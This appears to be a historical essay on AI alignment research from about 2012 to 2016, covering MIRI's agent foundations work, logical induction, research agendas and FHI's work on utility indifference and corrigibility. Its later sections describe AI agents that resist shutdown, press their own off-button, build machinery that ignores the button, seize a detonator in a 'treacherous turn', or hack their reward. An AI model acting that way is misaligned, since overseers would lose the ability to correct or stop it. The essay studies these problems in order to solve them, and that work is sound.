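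Critch also showed that the two programs don't need to be alike. Each must cooperate whenever it finds a short enough proof that the other will, and must allow longer proofs against opponents with longer code. If both limits are above some threshold, the programs cooperate. The theorem guarantees that a threshold exists but doesn't give its size. Critch therefore replaced programs that were impossible to run with ones that were possible, but didn't show that they could run with a reasonable amount of computation. The paper appeared in the *Journal of Symbolic Logic* only in 2019, according to the references in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022), so a count of journal articles up to 2016 would miss it.

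### Logical induction

By the time of MIRI's agenda, several people had proposed ways to assign probabilities to unproved mathematical statements, such as a claim about the distant digit of π in the first section, but none was fully satisfactory. In 2013, Marcus Hutter and others defined a set of starting probabilities with good properties, but Will Sawin and Abram Demski showed the same year that no computer could even approximate it. Demski and Paul Christiano had each proposed alternatives.

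In September 2016 five MIRI researchers published a more general answer. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) treats a reasoner's probabilities as prices in a market. Every mathematical statement has a share that pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. A reasoner that gives a statement a probability of 30% is offering to buy or sell shares in it at 30 cents. Meanwhile a slow process of deduction keeps proving theorems, and the reasoner sets new prices each day.

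The other participants are traders, which are strategies for buying and selling at the reasoner's prices. Each trader must run in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps it takes by day n can't grow faster than some fixed power of n. Roughly, a reasoner meets the logical induction criterion if no such trader with a limited tolerance for losses can make unlimited profits. A reasoner that meets the criterion is called a logical inductor.

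Suppose a reasoner keeps pricing "the nth digit of π is a 7" at 30 cents for later and later digits, where a share pays a dollar if the statement is true. A trader can sell one share for each digit. About one share in ten will cost the trader a dollar, so it will make an average of 20 cents a share, and its profits will grow without limit. If the price stayed at 4 cents, the trader could buy shares instead and make an average of 6 cents on each. A logical inductor has to avoid both mistakes, so its price for late digits must settle at about 10 cents.

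At 10 cents a trader could still make money if it knew which digits were 7s. The example assumes that nobody has a quick way to predict late digits. If somebody found one, a trader could use it, and the reasoner's prices would have to reflect the pattern too. The traders have to be quick because one with unlimited time could calculate every digit before betting, and no reasoner with less time could avoid losing to it.

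The criterion also makes the reasoner respect logical relationships before it can calculate the answers. If it prices each of the ten possible values of a digit at 12 cents, a trader can sell one share in each for a total of $1.20. Exactly one of the ten statements is true, so the trader pays out $1 and keeps 20 cents. If the reasoner keeps making this mistake for new digits, the trader's profits grow without limit. The ten prices must therefore eventually add up to about $1, even for digits that the reasoner is nowhere near calculating.

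"Logical Induction" (Garrabrant et al., 2016) adapts an old argument for ordinary probability theory. In work published in the 1930s, Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti justified the laws of probability by showing that anyone whose betting odds break those laws can be offered bets that lose money whatever happens. That standard is too strict for a reasoner with limited time, because the reasoner would have to notice every logical relationship at once. The paper weakens the standard to cover only betting strategies that can be computed quickly.

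Many other properties follow from the same criterion. Over time, a logical inductor's probabilities become logically consistent. It learns what its own probabilities are without running into paradoxes of self-reference. It also learns to trust its future beliefs more than its present ones. This is a form of trust in a better-informed version of itself, so it bears on the Löbian obstacle. But a logical inductor doesn't make decisions, so the result does not explain how an agent should approve a successor.

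The researchers proved that a computer program can meet the criterion and gave an algorithm that does, but the algorithm is useless in practice. It wastes computing resources and cannot choose which questions to think about. Most of its guarantees apply only in the long run, and the bounds on how long that takes are poor. A logical inductor could give absurd prices for the first million days and still meet the criterion. The paper describes the algorithm as "a theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical account of how to manage logical uncertainty".

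Logical induction was arguably the programme's biggest success before 2017. In its research agenda, MIRI had called for satisfactory starting probabilities over logical statements that a limited reasoner could approximate, and had warned that nobody knew which desirable properties were compatible. Garrabrant and colleagues showed that many of these properties were compatible and derived them all from one condition, though they called their result a partial solution.

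### Reflective oracles and the grain of truth problem

Another result concerns agents that try to predict each other. A Bayesian agent starts with a list of strategies its opponent might be using and a probability for each. It updates these probabilities as it watches the opponent, and plays the best response. If the opponent's real strategy is on the list with a probability above zero, the agent's beliefs contain a "grain of truth", and it will learn to predict the opponent. According to a theorem about repeated games, agents who all start with a grain of truth will end up close to a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone.

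It is hard to write a list of strategies that works for both players, because the best response to the whole list is often not on it. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) gives an example from the repeated prisoner's dilemma. If the list contains only strategies that cooperate until a certain round, or until the opponent defects, and then defect for ever, the best response is also on the list, so two agents who use it can learn to predict each other. If the list also includes tit-for-tat, which cooperates at first and then copies the opponent's last move, the best response is no longer on the list, so each agent faces an opponent it had ruled out.

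The solution relies on a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that programs can query about other programs. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano had introduced the idea in *Reflective Oracles* (2015). A program can use the oracle to check, for example, whether another program outputs 1 with a probability greater than one half, even if the other program also uses the oracle.

This seems to invite a paradox, because a program could query the oracle about which output the program is more likely to give, 0 or 1, and then give the other one. Any fixed answer would be wrong. A reflective oracle answers such a question at random, with equal chances of 0 and 1. The program then outputs each of them half the time, so neither is more likely and neither answer is wrong. The oracle has to be right only when the true probability differs from the number in the question, which here is one half.

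Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein used such an oracle to define a very large class of strategies. It includes every strategy that an ordinary computer could follow and the best responses of Bayesian agents that consider the whole class. Two such agents can therefore model each other as equals. Leike's doctoral thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), also makes the point that such an agent never rules out its opponents' real strategies, even when those opponents are equally capable Bayesians.

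They also proved that a computer can approximate a reflective oracle. A program can produce answers that get closer and closer to the right ones, but nobody running it can tell how close they are. Like logical induction, this result shows what is possible in principle.

A grain of truth is not always enough for agents to approach a Nash equilibrium when they also have to learn how their environment works. If some mistakes are permanent, a Bayesian agent may avoid risky actions and never find out that one of them was good. The paper shows that agents explore enough to eventually come close to a Nash equilibrium if they use Thompson sampling, which means picking a hypothesis at random according to its probability and acting for a while as if it were true.

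### What the decision theory papers claimed

MIRI's main decision theory paper of the period was Soares and Fallenstein's *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*. It contains the detailed argument for the agenda's claim that nobody yet had a satisfactory definition of a good decision.

The natural way to define a good decision is to work out, for each available action, what would happen if the agent took it, and then choose the action with the best result. This is difficult for an AI that is a deterministic program, because it will take only one action in a given situation. Evaluating any other action means supposing that the program produces an output it logically cannot produce.

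Decision theories differ on what would happen under each choice, so they can recommend different choices. Causal decision theory, which considers only what a choice causes, recommends defecting against an exact copy of oneself, as in the previous section's example. MIRI argued that a correct theory must also respect logical constraints, such as the fact that two copies of a program can't give different outputs.

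Exact copies are an easy case, but the agenda also covered imperfect matches. Suppose the other player makes the same move as the agent 98% of the time. If the agent assumes this holds whichever move it chooses, cooperating is worth 0.98 × 2 = 1.96 points on average, and defecting is worth 0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × 3 = 1.04. With these payoffs, cooperating is better whenever the match is above 75%. But the agent needs to know when it is justified in treating the other player's move as depending on its own. Two programs might match because they run the same calculation, or because they both happen to defect against nearly everyone. MIRI said the missing piece was a theory of "logical counterfactuals", which nobody yet understood how to evaluate.

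The programme's positive claims were more modest. MIRI said that Wei Dai's updateless decision theory systematically outperforms causal decision theory, citing a 2014 study by Daniel Hintze. It also described FairBot and PrudentBot as promising models of agents that take account of logical links.

Critch used FairBot to make the case against causal decision theory more concrete. Suppose two FairBots run on computers in separate rooms and print their moves at the same moment. Nothing that one prints can affect the other, so from a causal point of view either would do better to print "defect". But the outcome in which it defects and the other cooperates is impossible, because FairBot cooperates only if it has a proof that its opponent will cooperate. A defender of causal decision theory could reply that this shows which program is best to submit, not which move is best once the programs are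 running. Critch answers that an algorithm whose opponent can read its code cannot treat its move as an independent choice.

These papers identified cases in which standard decision theory recommends actions that seem wrong, and explained why such cases might arise more often for software than for people. But at the end of 2016 there was still no general procedure for identifying the best action for a given agent and environment. It was also unclear how much this mattered for safety. MIRI worried that a system could be highly capable despite using a flawed decision theory, and would then systematically act badly even if its goals were good.

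### How much of this came from outside MIRI?

People who didn't work for MIRI did a substantial part of the research, especially at the start. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff refined their work on tiling agents at MIRI's November 2012 workshop, with help from Mihaly Barasz and Paul Christiano, and again at a workshop in April 2013. The FairBot paper began at the April workshop.

Forum writer Vladimir Slepnev had already proved one of the main results, that two FairBots cooperate, in an unpublished draft, and the 2014 paper reproduced his proof with permission. Barasz and colleagues also thanked fifteen people by name for comments, including Wei Dai, Bill Hibbard, Daniel Dewey and Stuart Armstrong, as well as the readers of LessWrong. Interest spread to local groups too, and in September 2013 LessWrong users in Urbana-Champaign, Illinois, advertised a meetup on "the löbstacle".

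Christiano, then a doctoral student at the University of California, Berkeley, appears in this work more often than any other outsider. He worked on tiling agents at the 2012 workshop, co-wrote the FairBot and reflective oracle papers, and proposed a way to assign logical probabilities. Critch wrote that Christiano's belief that a bounded version of Löb's theorem should exist had strongly influenced his own decision to look for one.

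The Australian National University was the main academic contributor. Jan Leike was there when he wrote the grain of truth paper with Taylor and Fallenstein. A MIRI-sponsored workshop led to a 2016 paper by Tom Everitt and others at the university on whether rational agents would change their own goals.

We can get a rough idea of the balance by looking at who wrote seven central papers. The table counts Fallenstein as MIRI staff throughout, since Fallenstein was at MIRI by the end of 2014.

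| Work | Authors at MIRI | Other authors |
|---|---|---|
| Tiling agents, 2013 | Yudkowsky | Herreshoff |
| FairBot and PrudentBot, 2014 | Yudkowsky, Fallenstein | Barasz, Christiano, Herreshoff, LaVictoire |
| *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, 2014 | Soares, Fallenstein | None |
| Reflective oracles, 2015 | Fallenstein, Taylor | Christiano |
| Bounded Löb's theorem, 2016 | Critch | None |
| Grain of truth, 2016 | Leike's co-authors Taylor and Fallenstein | Leike |
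| Logical induction, 2016 | Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen, Critch, Soares, Taylor | None |

If each paper counts equally and its authors share the credit equally, outsiders get about 26% of the total. Herreshoff is a borderline case because he worked so closely with Yudkowsky, and counting him with MIRI lowers the figure to 17%. Seven papers are a small sample, and authorship is a crude measure of effort. Leike gets credit for a full third of a paper, while Slepnev and the people who commented on drafts get none.

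An estimate of the whole programme based on MIRI's budget would miss some of the outside work. The budget does include part of that work, because MIRI paid for workshops. But the US National Science Foundation partly supported Patrick LaVictoire while he worked on the FairBot paper, and forum writers were mostly unpaid. If authorship is a fair guide to effort, the whole programme was about 20% to 35% larger than the part MIRI's own researchers carried out.

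## What did the research agendas of 2014 to 2016 ask for?

Agent foundations in the narrow sense takes up most of the technical agenda that MIRI published in December 2014, but only a small part of the much broader research priorities that FLI published in January 2015. Two agendas followed in 2016, both about machine learning. In June, researchers from Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley listed five safety problems that they considered ready for experiments, and five weeks later MIRI announced its second agenda. Meanwhile, Paul Christiano was working out his own programme in informal essays.

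### MIRI's first agenda

In *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) called for a theory that would begin with a precise description of the problem an intelligent system has to solve. They warned that a capable search process can find solutions its designers never imagined. Their example was a genetic algorithm, a program that improves designs by variation and selection, which Jon Bird and Paul Layzell described in 2002. Its task was to make an oscillator, but it turned tracks on the circuit board into a makeshift radio that amplified signals from nearby computers.

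The previous section covered three of the agenda's four narrow topics, which were decision theory, logical uncertainty and reasoning about smarter successors, which MIRI called "Vingean reflection". The fourth, realistic world-models, addresses the fact that a real AI runs on hardware inside the world it is trying to predict, which older theories of learning left out. In Ray Solomonoff's 1964 model, for example, the agent stands outside its environment, receives one bit at a time from it and predicts the next. A second difficulty is connecting the agent's goals to what it learns. Suppose an agent's goal is to make as much diamond as possible, and its designers defined diamond as an arrangement of atoms. If the agent comes to model the world with quantum physics, it needs a way to find those atoms in the new model.

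The agenda's discussion of error tolerance includes a toy problem about a shutdown button. An agent that scores 10 for finishing its work and 0 for shutting down has a reason to stop anyone from pressing the button, but if shutting down scores 12, it has a reason to press the button itself. Stuart Armstrong proposed making the agent indifferent between the two outcomes, but Soares and Fallenstein considered this only a partial solution.

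A system that learns values from examples may draw the wrong conclusion from them. Designers might label many observations of happy people "good" and many of suffering people "bad". The simplest rule that fits these labels could be that people value human-shaped things that look happy, and the system might then build smiling animatronics. Soares and Fallenstein wanted systems that notice when their examples fit more than one rule and ask their operators which one they meant.

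The agenda names fifteen open problems across its six topics. Eight belong to agent foundations in the narrow sense, three concern error tolerance, and four concern value learning. The agenda describes one of the fifteen, how to act under moral uncertainty, as philosophical.

### Why MIRI chose these topics

MIRI chose topics that it considered tractable, uncrowded, focused and "unable to be outsourced to forerunners of the target AI system". Tractable topics had concrete problems on which researchers could make progress immediately, and uncrowded ones had few people already working on them. Focused topics would help people build aligned systems in particular, not just more intelligent ones.

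The condition about forerunners concerns work that people could safely leave to earlier AI systems. An AI with poor vision has a reason to improve computer vision, because better vision helps with almost any goal, so people could leave much of that work to it. But an AI with a reason to deceive its programmers is a bad choice for designing systems that don't deceive.

These conditions explain the agenda's balance better than the importance of each topic does. Soares and Fallenstein called value learning "vital", but thought that reliable agent design offered the most questions researchers could already tackle. They also left out program verification, which they considered "absolutely crucial", because an active community was already studying it.

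An agenda of problems chosen because few people work on them is not evidence of what the field as a whole preferred. If 95 researchers worked on verification and five on decision theory, an organisation following MIRI's rule would choose decision theory, and readers would learn little from its agenda about the work on verification. If MIRI judged the crowding correctly, its agenda is evidence that most researchers were working on something else.

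Whether the topics were focused on alignment is debatable. Soares and Fallenstein acknowledged that some people thought the agenda sounded like general AI theory, and conceded that a good theory of logical uncertainty might help anyone build more intelligent systems. But they expected it to help much more with building aligned systems. They reasoned that developers could reach superintelligence with flawed methods that happened to work, while alignment would require knowing why the methods worked. This is plausible, but they supported it mostly with the history of computer chess, and it was too early to test it on advanced AI.

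### FLI's priorities

The computer scientists and physicist behind FLI's document had a much wider brief. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016), in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, covered unemployment, liability for driverless cars, autonomous weapons and privacy as well as technical safety. They divided the technical work into four parts:

- Verification means proving that a system meets its formal requirements.
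- Validity means making sure that those requirements don't lead to unwanted behaviour.
- Security means preventing outsiders from manipulating the system.
- Control means letting people correct a system after it starts running.

Verifying that a system follows its instructions isn't enough if the instructions are wrong. A robot vacuum cleaner instructed to clean up as much dirt as possible can empty its dirt container onto the floor and clean up the same dirt again. Proving that it follows its instructions perfectly wouldn't rule this out. The designers should have specified a clean floor as the goal.

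Each of the four parts appears twice, once for the short term and once for the long term. MIRI's influence is clear in the long-term half. Under verification, Russell and colleagues described the Löbian obstacle. Under validity, they listed reasoning with limited computation, correlations between agents' decisions, agents embedded in their environments, and logical uncertainty. They cited MIRI's papers on most of these topics, but also work by academics such as Joseph Halpern and Moshe Tennenholtz. Under control, they discussed corrigibility.

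The document was the basis for an open letter that collected over 8,000 signatures, and FLI later funded research in line with it. The signatures are weak evidence of support for agent foundations, because people could sign because they worried about driverless cars or unemployment, without any interest in agent foundations. Still, MIRI's topics had entered a mainstream list of priorities within weeks of MIRI publishing its own agenda.

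### Problems ready for experiments

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) described "accidents", meaning harmful behaviour that a machine learning system's designers didn't intend. It grouped five problems by where the design goes wrong. The objective may be wrong, which leads to negative side effects and reward hacking. It may be right but take too many resources to check often, which is the problem of scalable oversight. The system may also cause harm because of how it learns, either by trying dangerous actions or by meeting situations unlike its training data.

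"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" uses an office-cleaning robot as its running example. Designers could subtract points when the robot changes its surroundings, to stop it from knocking over a vase on its way across the room. Suppose the direct route earns 10 points but breaks the vase, while a detour earns 9. A 5-point penalty cuts the direct route to 5 points, so the robot takes the detour.

Defining "change" is difficult. A robot that loses points whenever the room differs from its starting state has a reason to stop people from moving their own chairs. Designers could instead compare the room with how it would have looked if the robot had done nothing. But doing nothing isn't always harmless, for example when the robot is holding a heavy box.

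MIRI included the same problem in its 2014 agenda under the name "domesticity", and asked how an agent could avoid affecting the physical world when its own memory is physical. Amodei and colleagues proposed training an agent to move a block through a simulated room full of vases, changing the layout every time, and testing whether it learned to avoid breaking things without being told to.

The two agendas differed in the same way on reward hacking. The cleaning robot might close its eyes if it is rewarded for seeing no mess. Amodei and colleagues cited the same makeshift radio as MIRI, but they suggested practical defences, such as having a second system search for cases where the first system's reward differs from human judgement. They also proposed simulated environments in which an agent could distort its own perception, to test whether it would learn to pursue the real goal instead.

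"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" described the focus of earlier work on reward hacking as "predominantly theoretical". But safe exploration already had a sizable literature, and Amodei and colleagues called it arguably the most studied of their five problems. In their example, a robot should experiment with ways of mopping but shouldn't put a wet mop in an electrical socket. Researchers in reinforcement learning had been studying this problem without needing MIRI's agenda.

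Amodei and colleagues described MIRI's work as more philosophical than theirs and said that neither MIRI nor FHI had focused much on modern machine learning. Olah (2016) went further in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, Google's announcement of their paper, and called most previous discussion of AI safety risks "very hypothetical and speculative". This fits the popular account of the early field, but Olah was introducing a paper whose selling point was its concreteness, and he was describing discussion in general, most of which had nothing to do with agent foundations.

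### Christiano's essays on human approval

Christiano co-wrote the paper, and its discussion of scalable oversight draws heavily on his earlier essays about training AI systems. The basic idea is to reward a system for work that a person would approve of after careful inspection. For the cleaning robot, the ideal measure might be how happy the user would be after examining the office for several hours. Nobody has time to do that after every cleaning, so the robot has to learn mostly from signals that are easier to check, such as whether any dirt is visible.

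Amodei and colleagues drew heavily on one of his essays in describing semi-supervised reinforcement learning, in which a system sees its reward only some of the time. In one proposed experiment, an agent learning to balance a pole would see its reward in a random 10% of attempts, and the researchers would check whether it learned nearly as well as an agent that always saw the reward. The cleaning robot could use its few careful evaluations to learn when visible dirt is a good guide and when it isn't. Hiding a mess under the rug would then be a bad strategy, because it makes visible dirt a misleading guide.

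Christiano also influenced MIRI's second agenda, *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016), which credits conversations with him for inspiring some of its topics. It also cites his argument that alignment techniques must keep working as systems become more capable, or a gap will open between what people can do efficiently with machine learning and what they can do safely. Christiano had worked on agent foundations too, so we can't divide the researchers of the period neatly into MIRI theorists and machine learning researchers.

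### MIRI's second agenda

Jessica Taylor of MIRI announced the new programme on 4 May 2016, before Amodei and colleagues published their paper. She, Patrick LaVictoire and Andrew Critch made up half of MIRI's research team. According to MIRI (2016), the three planned to spend most of their time on the programme for at least a year, and the rest on the existing agenda.

MIRI added the new programme because it was uncertain how advanced AI would arrive. The agent foundations agenda made few assumptions about when advanced AI would come or what it would look like. The new programme was meant for a future in which it came fairly soon and resembled existing machine learning systems. In a talk that August, MIRI said it was assuming, among other things, that human-level AI might arrive within twenty years and that it was possible to build systems limited to particular tasks.

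Taylor and colleagues listed eight problems. Three are about keeping people involved in a system's decisions, and the other five are about making the system safer when it acts alone. MIRI's announcement, *New paper* (2016), illustrates two of the eight with a cooking robot that has an empty fridge. A robot that can identify ambiguity asks when it is unsure whether cats are food, while one with conservative concepts assumes they aren't, because leaving out a possible ingredient is safer than cooking a pet.

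MIRI said in July that "about half" of its time would go to the new agenda, and it repeated the estimate in August (MIRI, 2016). The May plan implies slightly less, since half the team spending 80% of its time on machine learning would amount to 40% of the total.

The change seems to have been smaller than MIRI announced. Most of what it published in 2017 was still on agent foundations, including a clearer presentation of logical induction and a new account of its decision theory. Abram Demski and Mihaly Barasz, the next two researchers MIRI hired, both planned to work mainly on agent foundations. Taylor left in 2017, and MIRI cancelled the machine learning agenda.

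MIRI probably spent more than two thirds of its 2016 research time on the original agenda. Even if it switched half of its research to machine learning at the beginning of May, it spent all of its research time on the original agenda for four months and half of it for the other eight, which comes to two thirds of the year's total.

### How much of the listed work was agent foundations?

The table sorts every problem on the four lists by how the researchers proposed to study it. A question about machine learning systems counts as machine learning even if MIRI's first agenda contained a similar one. FLI's long-term section on validity has three rows because its parts belong in different categories. Christiano's essays don't appear separately because they weren't a list of problems.

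| Agenda | Problem | The question | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soares and Fallenstein | Realistic world-models | How can an agent learn about a world that contains it? | Narrow |
| | Decision theory | Which available action is best? | Narrow |
| | Logical uncertainty | How likely is an unproved mathematical statement? | Narrow |
| | Vingean reflection | How can an agent judge a smarter successor? | Narrow |
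| | Error tolerance | What would make an agent accept correction? | Wide only |
| | Value learning | How can an agent learn what people want? | Wide only |
| Russell and colleagues | Economics | How can society share the gains from AI? | Other |
| | Law and ethics | Who is responsible for what an AI does? | Other |
| | Verification, short-term | Does the system meet its requirements? | Other |
| | Validity, short-term | Are those the right requirements? | Other |
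| | Security, short-term | Can outsiders manipulate the system? | Other |
| | Control, short-term | Can people take over when necessary? | Other |
| | Verification, long-term | How can anyone verify a system that rewrites itself? | Narrow |
| | Validity: learned concepts | Do a system's concepts still work in very new situations? | Machine learning |
| | Validity: foundations | How should a limited agent reason and decide? | Narrow |
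| | Validity: values | How can a system acquire human values? | Wide only |
| | Security, long-term | How can developers contain an unsafe system? | Other |
| | Control, long-term | What would stop a system from resisting shutdown? | Wide only |
| Amodei and colleagues | Negative side effects | How can a system do its task without causing other damage? | Machine learning |
| | Reward hacking | What would stop a system from cheating to get its reward? | Machine learning |
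| | Scalable oversight | How can a system learn from a few careful evaluations? | Machine learning |
| | Safe exploration | How can a system try new actions safely? | Machine learning |
| | Distributional shift | How can a system cope with unfamiliar situations? | Machine learning |
| Taylor and colleagues | Inductive ambiguity identification | When do the training data leave the answer open? | Machine learning |
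| | Robust human imitation | How can a system copy people doing difficult tasks? | Machine learning |
| | Informed oversight | How can a system help people judge its actions? | Machine learning |
| | Generalizable environmental goals | How can a goal refer to the world instead of sensor readings? | Machine learning |
| | Conservative concepts | How can a system learn to exclude odd cases? | Machine learning |
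| | Impact measures | How can designers discourage large side effects? | Machine learning |
| | Mild optimization | How can a system stop at "good enough"? | Machine learning |
| | Averting instrumental incentives | What would remove a system's reasons to deceive people? | Machine learning |

Of the 31 problems, six (19%) are agent foundations in the narrow sense. Another four count only in the wide sense, for a total of ten (32%). Fourteen (45%) are machine learning and seven (23%) are something else.

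Seven of the machine learning classifications are disputable because the problems closely resemble topics in MIRI's first agenda. MIRI published a chart of such matches but warned that some were very rough. The chart treats impact measures as the same problem as domesticity and lists ambiguity identification in both MIRI agendas. Looser matches connect side effects to domesticity, distributional shift to ambiguity identification, and both reward hacking and environmental goals to realistic world-models. Taylor and colleagues also treated corrigibility as part of averting instrumental incentives. Classifying all seven by subject instead of method raises agent foundations' share to 26% in the narrow sense and 55% in the wide sense.

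The shares also depend on how finely we divide the agendas. If we keep the table's categories but count MIRI's fifteen named open problems instead of its six topics, the shares are 25% and 48%. A programme can therefore look bigger than it was because its agenda lists many small problems.

The date makes an even larger difference. Before June 2016 there were only the lists from MIRI and FLI. Without FLI's six short-term topics, they contain twelve problems, of which six (50%) are agent foundations in the narrow sense and ten (83%) in the wide sense. Adding the two lists from 2016 lowers the shares to 24% and 40%. But the early figures come from only two documents, and these aren't independent judgements about what mattered, because FLI's borrowed from MIRI's.

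### How long was MIRI's agenda the only one?

MIRI's agenda was the only detailed technical one aimed mainly at advanced AI for about eighteen months, from 23 December 2014 until Amodei and colleagues published theirs in June 2016. FLI's document came out well before June 2016, but it covered most long-term topics in a paragraph or less. Christiano's 2015 essays have a stronger claim to count as an agenda, and if they do, the period lasted a year or less.

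One could also argue that MIRI's agent foundations agenda was the only alignment agenda for nineteen months, until MIRI released its machine learning agenda on 27 July 2016. This stricter count excludes the agenda by Amodei and colleagues because it focused on modern systems. They expected their work to help with long-term risks, but didn't think they needed to discuss superintelligence to study accidents.

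By the end of 2016 there was no single standard agenda. In a survey of safety research for FLI, last edited on 2 January 2017, Mallah (2017) acknowledged borrowing heavily from the same four documents. He had helped draft FLI's priorities, so his choice of sources isn't fully independent, but it suggests that people compiling such surveys now treated agent foundations as one of several approaches.

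## What did the Future of Humanity Institute work on?

FHI was mainly a strategy institute with a small group of technical researchers. That group did early work on corrigibility, which became part of MIRI's 2014 agenda, but it did little agent foundations research in the narrow sense.

### From human enhancement to AI

In *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, Sandberg (2024) recalls that the ethics of human enhancement was a major focus for FHI's first few years. He worked at FHI and warns that his history is neither unbiased nor complete. FHI's researchers had long discussed the risks of AI, but AI safety became a major focus only around 2010. FHI hired Stuart Armstrong and Daniel Dewey as technical AI safety researchers in 2011 and 2012.

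The LessWrong post *Link dump Future of Humanity Institute technical reports* lists nine reports from 2008 to 2013. Only one is about controlling an AI. Two more are about AI strategy: a poll on the future of machine intelligence and a model of an arms race between developers. The other six cover subjects such as global catastrophes and copying human brains into computers.

One of those six reports comes close to MIRI's decision theory. In it, Armstrong argued that an agent which may have copies needs to consider whether the copies' decisions are linked, as well as what probabilities to assign. The report isn't about AI safety, but counting it would raise agent foundations in the wide sense from one of the nine reports to two.

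### *Superintelligence* and the openness paper

Bostrom began a book on existential risk in 2009, but the chapter on AI kept growing and became *Superintelligence* (2014). He had already made some of its main arguments about the goals of intelligent machines in a 2012 paper. According to Sandberg, the book also offers a framework for working out how people could improve the outcome. Most of the book is therefore macrostrategy.

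Technical researchers also used the book's ideas. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) takes its names for two dangers from the book. In a "treacherous turn", an AI does what its programmers want only until it is powerful enough to avoid correction. In a "perverse instantiation", it satisfies its goal as literally stated but not as intended. These ideas helped define the problem that MIRI and FHI were working on, but didn't provide a way to design an agent that avoids it.

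Bostrom's paper on openness, which he finished in April 2016, is a clearer case of macrostrategy. It weighs the costs and benefits of AI developers sharing their research, and considers whether one power or several would end up in control and how developers might race each other.

The 2013 arms race report, by Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman, shows why sharing information isn't obviously good. In their model, teams take more precautions when there are few of them, when they agree with each other's values, and when skill matters more than risk-taking. They take the most risks when they know how capable their own team or their opponents are. Openness could therefore make a race more dangerous by revealing who is ahead. The model is simple and leaves out possible benefits of openness, such as outsiders checking a developer's safety work.

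### Utility indifference

*Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010), the one report on controlling an AI, introduced an idea that FHI and MIRI later developed together. Armstrong imagined a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to blow up an AI at the first sign of betrayal. An AI planning to betray people would first have to take control of the explosives, the detonator or the person. If it didn't care whether the explosives went off, it would probably skip that step, because a simpler plan is less likely to fail. The detonator would then still work when people needed it.

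Armstrong wanted to achieve this without having to understand everything the AI valued. His method picks an event that would trigger the explosives, such as a particular result of a quantum measurement, and corrects the AI's score whenever the event happens:

corrected score = original score − U₁ + U₀

Here U₁ is the AI's expected score if the event happens, and U₀ is its expected score if the event doesn't happen, both given the same history up to that point. The correction makes them equal, so the AI gains nothing by changing the event's probability.

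Armstrong warned that an AI able to rewrite itself might not keep the correction, for example if another agent threatened to blow up any AI that had it. Or the AI might keep the correction but raise the value of betrayal in situations where the event never comes up.

### How corrigibility failed in the toy model

Soares and colleagues adapted the method to a shutdown button. In their model, the agent acts once, the programmers press the button or leave it alone, and the agent acts again. It has one utility function for normal work, N, and another for shutting down properly, S:

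- If nobody presses the button, the agent's score is N.
- If somebody presses it, the score is S + f.
- f = (expected N if nobody presses) − (expected S if somebody presses)

The correction f depends on the agent's first action. In the previous section's example, finishing work was worth 10, while shutting down was worth either 0 or 12. The correction adds 10 to the 0 and subtracts 2 from the 12, so shutting down is worth 10 either way. After someone presses the button, f can no longer change, so the agent does what S rewards, which is shutting down.

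Unfortunately, the agent has no reason to pass this behaviour on to the machines it builds. Suppose it is writing software to control heavy machinery on a building site. Software that ignores the button gives N a value of 10, while software that obeys it takes slightly longer to write and gives 9.9. If someone presses the button, S is −1,000 for machinery that keeps going and 0 for machinery that stops. This looks like a strong reason to write obedient software, but f cancels it:

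| Software | N if nobody presses | S if somebody presses | f | Corrected score after a press |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the button | 10 | −1,000 | 1,010 | 10 |
| Obeys the button | 9.9 | 0 | 9.9 | 9.9 |

The agent therefore writes the software that ignores the button. Soares and colleagues proved that it wouldn't accept even a slight loss in its normal work to preserve its shutdown behaviour.

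The correction can also give the agent a reason to press its own button. In one of their examples, N is 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, so watching the coin has an expected value of 5. But the agent could build a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button would then stay unpressed only after heads, so expected N without a press would be 10, and f would raise the agent's utility after a press to 10 as well. The agent therefore values building the arm twice as much as watching, even though the arm doesn't affect the coin.

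Soares and colleagues thought a different way of reasoning about hypothetical choices might fix the coin problem. That would make this part of corrigibility depend on decision theory, one of the narrow topics. They thought the problem of passing on shutdown behaviour was harder, because it follows from the compensation itself. Armstrong's version of the method avoids this second problem, but his agents act as if they had false beliefs and may take bad gambles. Soares and colleagues concluded that nobody yet had a satisfactory solution.

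MIRI announced the paper in October 2014, before a workshop the following January. Armstrong wrote it with three MIRI researchers. Giving FHI a quarter of the credit probably understates its role, because the central technique came from Armstrong's work there.

### Safely interruptible agents

An agent can also learn to avoid interruptions without ever reasoning about its shutdown button. *Safely Interruptible Agents*, a 2016 paper by Laurent Orseau of Google DeepMind and Armstrong, describes a robot that can sort boxes in a warehouse for a reward of 0.6 or carry boxes in from outside for a reward of 1. It rains half the time, and when it does, people shut the robot down and carry it inside, so it gets nothing. If we ignore the time it takes to walk out, going outside is worth about 0.5 on average, so the robot learns to stay indoors, even though its designers wanted it to fetch the boxes.

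"Safely Interruptible Agents" defines a learning method as safely interruptible if, in the long run, the agent behaves as though nobody will interrupt it again. Whether a method has this property depends on how it learns from each step.

Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard methods that keep a running estimate of how good each action is in each situation. Both update the estimate using the reward they have just received plus the value of what comes next. They differ in how they calculate that value:

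- Q-learning uses the best available next action, even if the agent does something else.
- Sarsa uses the next action the agent actually takes.

When people shut the robot down outside, Q-learning still bases its estimate of the value of going out on the best action available there, carrying a box for a reward of 1. Sarsa uses the actual outcome, a shutdown worth 0. Over many trips, Q-learning's estimate approaches 1 and Sarsa's approaches 0.5, so only the Sarsa robot prefers to sort boxes for 0.6.

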